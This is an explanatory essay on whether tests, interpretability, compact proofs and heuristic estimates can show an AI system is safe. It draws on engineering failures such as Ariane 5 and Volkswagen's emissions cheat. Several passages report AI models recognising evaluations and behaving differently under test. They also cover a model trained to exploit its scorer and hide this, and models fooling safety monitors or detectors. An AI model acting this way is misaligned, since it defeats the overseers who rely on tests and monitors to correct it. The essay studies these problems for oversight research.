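The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996, after a failure in guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast. The official inquiry found that the developers had left the conversion unprotected because they had reasoned that the number could not get so large. Somebody who knew their reason would have known to check it against the new rocket's trajectory, but nobody could have learned from the record of successful flights that speed mattered.

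*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) makes a similar argument against relying on tests of advanced AI. A car might be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and hardly work at all in cold rain. Testers cannot safely reproduce a world in which AI systems run companies, invent technologies and have a real opportunity to take power, so developers need to understand the systems well enough to extrapolate. According to the post, engineers in other fields do this by first building a model that predicts how a device will perform, then running tests designed to produce many measurements, so that a mismatch can reveal something the model left out. A component of NASA's Parker Solar Probe worked on its first visit to the sun's outer atmosphere, although nobody could have tested it there beforehand.

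One success doesn't show how often this approach works, but it shows that engineers can have good reason for confidence before they have a track record in the conditions that matter. It is also a reason to want this kind of understanding of AI, though the same post says that nobody yet has such a model of an advanced AI system or knows how to build one.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Even tests under realistic conditions can mislead if the system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Ordinary software can do this. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and to turn their pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A longer record of passing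 the same kind of test would not have revealed this.

Even if an AI model is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, as Shen describes it, it can behave differently in a test than in a real task, because the two are different inputs.

Suppose that a system would misbehave on a fraction $f$ of tasks if it took them to be real, that it recognises a fraction $g$ of tests, and that it always behaves well in the tests it recognises. If recognition is unrelated to the temptation to misbehave, $n$ clean tests support only the bound

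$$f \le \frac{3}{n(1-g)}.$$

The overseer needs ten times as many tests if the system recognises nine in ten of them, and no number is enough if it recognises them all.

Researchers have measured both how well models can recognise tests when asked and how often they say they are being tested without being asked. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to judge whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said, without being asked, that it thought it was in a test in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated tester.

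If 13 per cent were the true value of $g$, the overseer would need only about 3.4 million tests instead of 3 million. But the true value may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and far more capable models have appeared since both measurements. Models may also be more likely to recognise tests that tempt them to misbehave. A test of whether a model will steal a password needs an exposed password, which looks staged, while a request to tidy a spreadsheet does not. The average rate could then be low even if the model recognised nearly every test that might have revealed serious misbehaviour.

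Researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring them on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly monitor real use or build tests from real tasks, which should lower $g$. This helps less with actions so dangerous that developers can't let a model attempt them for real even once.

### What engineers actually rely on

In August 2019, participants in an open online thread about AI alignment disagreed about whether developers needed proofs of safety. One thought that testing could provide enough confidence, because people can recognise clear cases of deception even if nobody can define it exactly. This participant argued that engineers in other fields get most of their confidence from expensive tests, such as wind tunnel tests for rockets and crash tests for cars.

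Another participant, who expected disaster without proofs, replied that the proofs themselves were of minor importance. Once a team understands its system well enough to predict whether it is safe, a proof takes only moderate extra work, so the lack of a proof suggests a lack of understanding. For example, designing a program that sorts a list takes much the same insight as proving that the program works. In every branch of engineering this participant had studied, engineers began with the principles governing a design and used tests to catch simple mistakes, such as mixed-up units, or a phenomenon they had overlooked.

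The second participant also said that engineers can add a safety factor, such as making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but that nobody knows which number inside an AI system to double. In the dosing controller, however, the chief engineer does know which number to change. If she lowers the cap from 3.6 to 3.3, the meter can read 21 per cent high instead of 11 per cent before the concentration exceeds the limit. She could not have learned this from the 200 earlier plants.

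In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded the same month, Shah, an AI safety researcher, had less faith than MIRI in proofs of safety and more in researchers' ability to fix problems as they arose. John Wentworth replied to this kind of optimism in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He agrees that trying designs and fixing what goes wrong works in most fields, and infers that the danger from AI lies mainly in cases where this stops working. Demands for literal proof are now less common. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, answers "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, because any such proof could be wrong about the real world.

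The example of bridges largely supports the view of the participant who put understanding first, because engineers can't load each new bridge until it collapses, so they calculate its strength. In 1940 wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State four months after it opened, because its designers had overlooked how a light deck could twist in a steady wind. Engineers afterwards used wind tunnels to check for this problem, which is the kind of use the second participant had in mind for tests.

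Trust in aircraft rests partly on understanding and partly on track record. In 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 until one broke. Regulators required the wing to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, but it broke at about 1.45 times, which showed that the calculations had been slightly wrong. Airbus then strengthened the wing and used the test measurements to calculate that it would pass, without breaking another. Regulators also rely on records. They have let twin-engined airliners fly up to three hours from an airport if their engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours, which a large fleet can demonstrate within months. But they gave the Boeing 777 this permission in 1995, before it had carried a paying passenger, based on analysis and an unusually thorough test programme.

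Drugs are a counterexample to the claim that safety rests on understanding, because regulators approve them mainly on the results of trials. Even so, a drug that kills one patient in 1,000 could cause no deaths in a trial of 3,000, and many drugs interact with others that the trial's patients were not taking.

Terfenadine, an allergy drug, went on sale in the United States in 1985, and millions of people took it safely. Doctors then found that some patients who also took certain antifungal drugs or antibiotics developed dangerous heart rhythms. The liver normally breaks down almost all the terfenadine before it can affect the heart, but the other drugs blocked the enzyme responsible. Once researchers knew this, they could warn against any drug that strongly blocks the enzyme, without waiting for each combination to harm somebody. They also found that the breakdown product relieves allergies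 without the same risk to the heart, and it replaced terfenadine.

The drug's long record of safe use was genuine, but it depended on a working enzyme, and nobody could tell from the record alone when it would stop being reliable. Understanding why the drug was safe gave doctors reason to expect it to remain safe in some new conditions and become dangerous in others. The chief engineer benefits in the same way if her plant buys a meter that reads up to 8 per cent high, unlike any at the 200 earlier plants. She knows the cap allows for an 11 per cent error, so the new meter is acceptable if nothing else changes.

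But her calculation includes only the factors she knows about. The earlier plants had ageing pumps, careless deliveries and half-full pipes, and their record reflects these problems whether or not anyone noticed them. If two of the 200 plants had overdosed their customers for no known reason, she should be less confident in the calculation, even if she found no mistake in it.

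## Testing whether an overseer understands

The chief engineer's calculation helps only if she understands it, and her feeling that she understands it is poor evidence that she does. If understanding a rationale is an ability, other people can test it like any other ability, by setting tasks and counting mistakes.

### Predicting what a system will do

One test is to ask the person to predict what the system will do with an input they have not seen. This exposes a misunderstanding only if at least one question is one that the misunderstanding would lead them to answer wrongly. Suppose an operator at the water plant has picked up the rule that a meter error above 10 per cent is unsafe. He will answer correctly for errors of 5, 8, 15 and 20 per cent but wrongly for 11 per cent, because the concentration then reaches 3.6 × 1.11 = 3.996 milligrams per litre, which is just within the limit.

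An overseer can also score highly without understanding the AI system. If the system approves 95 per cent of requests, someone who always predicts approval will be right 95 per cent of the time.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal guarded against a similar problem in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They asked 32 trained participants to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations of other cases. They balanced the cases in which the model was right and wrong, so that participants could not do well just by solving the problems themselves. Of five kinds of explanation, one clearly helped people predict decisions about data in tables, and another helped them predict how a decision would change when the input changed. They found no clear evidence that the other three helped, and participants' ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones helped.

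Someone who can predict a system may still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both abilities in 3,800 people, using models that estimated New York apartment prices. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its estimates better. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to attend to. Testing only prediction would therefore have overstated how well prepared they were to oversee the model.

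### Rebuilding the argument

An examiner could test whether an engineer understands a system's rationale by taking it away and asking her to reconstruct it. This reveals gaps that she can miss while reading, much as writing out how a zip works shows people what they don't know about it. But an engineer who had memorised the rationale would pass, and one who gave a different, equally good argument might fail if the examiner marked her answer against the original.

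The examiner could make memorising less useful by changing the problem, for example by asking for a safe cap at the plant whose incoming water already contains chlorine. Somebody who knows only the original figures cannot work this out. In *An Assessment Model for Proof Comprehension in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2012), Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and colleagues recommend questions of this kind for mathematical proofs. They also recommend asking students to summarise a proof's main idea, divide it into parts and justify individual steps.

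An overseer cannot find what a rationale left out by reconstructing it. The dosing argument omitted the strength of the chlorine solution, so an engineer who reconstructed the argument perfectly would leave out the strength too.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to test whether a reader would notice a flaw is to insert one. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues sent a medical journal's reviewers an invented paper containing 10 major errors and 13 minor ones. Of the 203 who responded, 68 per cent did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39 per cent of the major errors on average, while the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17 per cent. Sara Schroter and colleagues repeated the exercise with 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* in 2008. They found an average of 2.58 of the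 nine major errors in the first paper, and training improved this only slightly.

Readers sometimes miss an error because they never ask the relevant question. Lara Alcock and Keith Weber gave 13 mathematics students an invalid proof that $\sqrt{n}$ grows without limit as $n$ increases. The proof showed that each term is larger than the one before and concluded that the terms grow without limit. This does not follow, since the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, and so on always increases but never passes 1. At first, only two students rejected the proof for a good reason. When the researchers asked whether the last line followed from the earlier ones, ten rejected it. The students had most of the knowledge they needed, so a test that included this question would have overstated how well they read proofs on their own.

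Planted errors also allow an estimate of how many real ones remain. If somebody plants $S$ errors, and a reader finds $s$ of them along with $n$ real errors, the estimated number of real errors is

$$N \approx \frac{nS}{s}.$$

A reader who finds four of ten planted errors, along with six real ones, has probably missed about nine other real ones. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful because the person planting errors can include only the kinds of mistake she has thought of.

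A short test also gives little evidence that a reader is good at noticing flaws. In the earlier calculation, rationales were much safer to rely on when the reader noticed nine flaws in ten. But even a reader who misses nothing must find 29 planted flaws before an examiner can say with 95 per cent confidence that she notices at least nine in ten, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

An overseer may also do worse once the test is over. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people looking for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. An overseer who expects planted flaws will probably read more carefully than one who has approved 50 sound designs in a row. Planting occasional flaws in her ordinary work would measure her performance more realistically, and might keep her alert.

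In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. Three of four teams of investigators discovered this objective. Those three could inspect the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only ask it questions. This is some of the best evidence that people can find a hidden problem in a language model, but the researchers had planted the problem and the investigators knew they were looking for one.

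### Intervening on a network's parts

An overseer can understand an explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the network it describes, so the explanation itself also needs to be tested. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts do, usually test explanations by changing those parts.

Suppose somebody claims that a particular pattern of activity in the AI system represents the meter's error, and that the system chooses its cap by dividing 4 by the highest possible ratio of reported flow to true flow. For an error of 5 per cent the system would propose 4/1.05, or about 3.81, and for an error of 15 per cent about 3.48. To test this by activation patching, a researcher records the pattern during the 5 per cent request and copies it into the network during the 15 per cent request. If the claim is right, the cap should change to 3.81. If it stays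 at 3.48, the network must be getting the error figure from somewhere else. A cruder technique, ablation, switches off the part of the network being tested and measures how much worse the output gets.

Switching off parts of a network and patching in activity copied from another run can both mislead an overseer. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how a small language model works out which person's name should end a sentence. When they switched off the parts that seemed to supply the name, performance barely fell because other parts took over. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching can also make a false explanation look true, because the copied activity can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

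Some convincing explanations have failed simpler checks. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues erased what networks had learned by replacing their trained weights with random numbers, and some kinds of map hardly changed. Those maps could look sensible because they traced the edges of objects, which are in the picture whatever the network does.

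A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler "features" that people can try to label. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on automated measures of interpretability, features from language models with random weights could score about as well as features from trained models. A label that fits a feature is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found something the model learned.

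A successful intervention can also be weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems. Kevin Meng and colleagues traced facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower to certain middle layers of a language model, then edited one of those layers to make the model place the tower in Rome. The edit seemed to be good evidence that the layer stored the fact, but in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and others found that the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layers were best to edit. Editing a layer where the fact did not seem to be stored often worked just as well.

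### Optimists and sceptics in 2025 and 2026

Amodei wanted interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. The auditing experiment gives this hope some support, and *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) says that progress should give greater assurance about how AI systems behave. But Anthropic's own researchers reported in 2025 that their main method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Google DeepMind's team found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and gave work on the autoencoders lower priority.

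In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a larger gap in understanding. He could measure how many randomly generated mathematics problems GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody could predict the number by analysing how the model works. He is nonetheless optimistic in principle, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a calculation, and he thinks neural networks differ only in being much more complicated.

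Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that researchers might locate a pattern inside a model, switch it on and off, and predict the effects, yet have no human concept for what it represents. They base this partly on the claim that a network's internal states have more possible properties than any language has finite descriptions. That argument is too general to prove much, since it also applies to the temperature of a room. They acknowledge that whether trained models use properties humans have no concept for is an empirical question. If models do, interventions alone will not show that anyone understands those properties.

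### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A stricter way to test an explanation is to use it in a proof. Consider a network with two units and one input:

$$y = \max(0,\ x) + \max(0,\ -x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Each unit can reach 1, so bounding the units separately gives a maximum of 2 for $y$. This bound is valid, but $y$ could reach it only if $x$ were 1 in one unit and −1 in the other. Someone who knows that the two units are never active together can see that $y$ equals $|x|$, so its true maximum is 1.

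Understanding a single pair of units saves little work, but it saves much more when the outputs of 20 such pairs, each with its own input, are added together. Bounding every unit separately takes 40 short steps and shows only that the total is at most 40. Checking every combination of active and inactive units gives the true maximum, 20, but there are $2^{40}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A person who understands the pairs can prove this maximum in 20 steps.

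Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this into a measure of understanding. They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A network can do this by giving each number a weight that grows rapidly with its size, then copying the number with the most weight. They found that these networks gave each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. The networks also had a component that could make the weights depend on the order of the numbers, but switching it off supported the researchers' account, because average accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

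They then wrote 102 kinds of proof that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. A proof that did not use an explanation of some part of the network had to assume that the part behaved in the most damaging way possible. The table gives average results for four of these proofs.

| Basis of the proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
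| Treating the network's main components separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Using more of the explanation to avoid checking cases | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignoring which quantities barely vary | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The proofs in the last two rows are about equally long, but one guarantees twice the accuracy because it uses an extra fact about the network. The other proof lacks that fact, so it gives the same variable different values in two places, as the naive bound on the two-unit network does.

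*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the two measurements as accuracy and simplicity. A good explanation has to improve one without losing too much of the other. The method can also expose explanations that only seem complete. For example, researchers had published competing accounts of how networks learn the multiplication tables of groups, which are abstract systems of symmetries. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) could not obtain a meaningful guarantee from those accounts alone. Its own explanation gave a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on one such group.

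*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found a similar gap in accounts of networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Earlier work had explained much of the calculation but treated one block of units as a black box to be run on every input. In the new account, those units approximate an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up slices.

A good explanation can still yield a weak guarantee. The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was small errors with no obvious pattern. In a real network these errors largely cancel out, but a proof must allow for the worst case unless somebody can explain why they cancel. If each layer could double an error, an initial error of one millionth could grow to about a million after 40 layers. There may be no short explanation of why this does not happen. The guarantee also depends on the researchers' skill at writing proofs, so an improvement may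 reflect better proof technique rather than better understanding.

The networks in the table are also tiny, with only 8,320 parameters each. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried a network with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. To avoid writing a new proof by hand for every network, it used a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers at once. The resulting proof gave meaningful bounds for individual blocks of units but none for the whole network, and the paper calls the method "not yet practically applicable to large models".

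Ablations suggested that this was partly because the features, despite their readable labels, left out much of what the network was using. When the researchers replaced the activity in the first layer with the crosscoder's description of it, they avoided over 90 per cent of the damage that switching off the corresponding block would have done, but in the last layer they avoided only 13 per cent. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead seeks provable guarantees for circuits, the groups of parts that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour.

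### Estimates that presume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones. The Alignment Research Center has pursued this idea through heuristic arguments, which combine interpretability with something like formal verification. Like a proof, a heuristic argument is based on the structure of a calculation, but it produces an estimate by assuming that two quantities are independent when nothing is known about how they are related. If someone later points out a relationship, the estimate is revised.

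Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, illustrate this with prime numbers. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. Assuming independence, the chance that both $x$ and $x+2$ are prime is

$$\frac{1}{13.8} \times \frac{1}{13.8} \approx \frac{1}{191}.$$

The same reasoning gives the same estimate for $x$ and $x+1$, but one of those two numbers is always even, so the true chance is zero. For $x$ and $x+2$, accounting for all the known relationships raises the estimate by about 30 per cent, to roughly 1 in 145. Mathematicians trust this figure although they have not even proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

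A true observation can also make an estimate worse, as Christiano and colleagues accept. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd, which makes $x+2$ twice as likely to be prime. Somebody who learned only this would raise her estimate from 1 in 191 to about 1 in 95, which is further from 1 in 145 than her original estimate. An AI system could similarly mislead an overseer by pointing out only the true relationships that make its design look safe.

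The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants such estimates for disasters too rare to find by testing. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$, so finding it would take about $10^{18}$ random tests. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability from about three million tests of the separate conditions. As with two controllers that might fail together, the estimate would be far too low if the conditions tended to occur at the same time.

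The best results so far are for untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such networks by calculating, layer by layer, how random inputs spread through them. For the same amount of computing, its best methods outperformed random testing by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 on networks with four. On networks with eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than random testing.

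Wu and colleagues also estimated the chance of a rare output. With about the computing needed for 5,695 random tests, their method had a typical error below 30 per cent for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Random testing on that budget would nearly always find no such event. An overseer would want this kind of advantage, but the method has good guarantees only for random networks. Training introduces structure that makes a network's quantities depend on one another, and Wu and colleagues leave the problem of trained networks open. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which it must identify such structure and use it to correct an estimate. It says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

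David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the full plan can work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he points out that a language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because of a fact about the world, and nothing inside the network explains that fact. An explanation of the model therefore has to assume some such facts. But if it could also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, it would be useless for detecting a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may assume.

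ARC said in a 2026 reply that its researchers now intend to explain everything about the computation and take as given only simple facts about the data. The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model, so they could not take it as given. This criterion is clearer, but it makes the task harder, and ARC has not yet shown that it can be done. In a discussion of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a commenter who liked the ideas wanted a more modest version that would check and improve the assumptions in existing interpretability work. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

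Even if ARC's approach succeeded completely, it would not make the overseer understand the network. ARC expects its explanations to be as large as the network and possibly as incomprehensible, so an algorithm would process them and output an estimate. The overseer would then need grounds to trust the algorithm, as readers of a machine-checked proof need grounds to trust the checker.

### Claims about large systems

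For overseers of large AI systems, the most important claims are ones like "this model will not subvert its developers' control", which is the kind Apollo Research agreed to examine at OpenAI. Prediction tests work on models of any size, but only for behaviour that is safe to let happen, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Interventions also work on large models. They can show that one part of a model contributes to deception, but they can't rule out that other parts do too.

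Proofs and heuristic estimates could in principle cover behaviour that nobody has seen, but both need a precise definition of the bad outcome and of the inputs the system will receive. The published compact proofs bound average accuracy, and a guarantee of 99.9 per cent would still allow one disastrous answer in 1,000. ARC suggests defining catastrophe using a detector built from other AI models, which would examine each output at length. It concedes that a sufficiently clever model could fool the detector, in which case even a perfect estimate of how often the detector flags an output would underestimate the danger.

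Tests of human readers are much closer to usable, because their difficulty depends on the length of the safety argument, not the size of the network. The water company could plant flaws in the rationales it sends to its chief engineer, and OpenAI could do the same with the safety cases its managers review. If a manager approved a safety case with planted evidence from an earlier version of the model, OpenAI would learn that her approval was weaker evidence of safety than it had assumed. If she caught every planted flaw, OpenAI would have good evidence that she reads carefully, but would still need to find out whether the monitors described in the document can detect a model that is trying to evade them.
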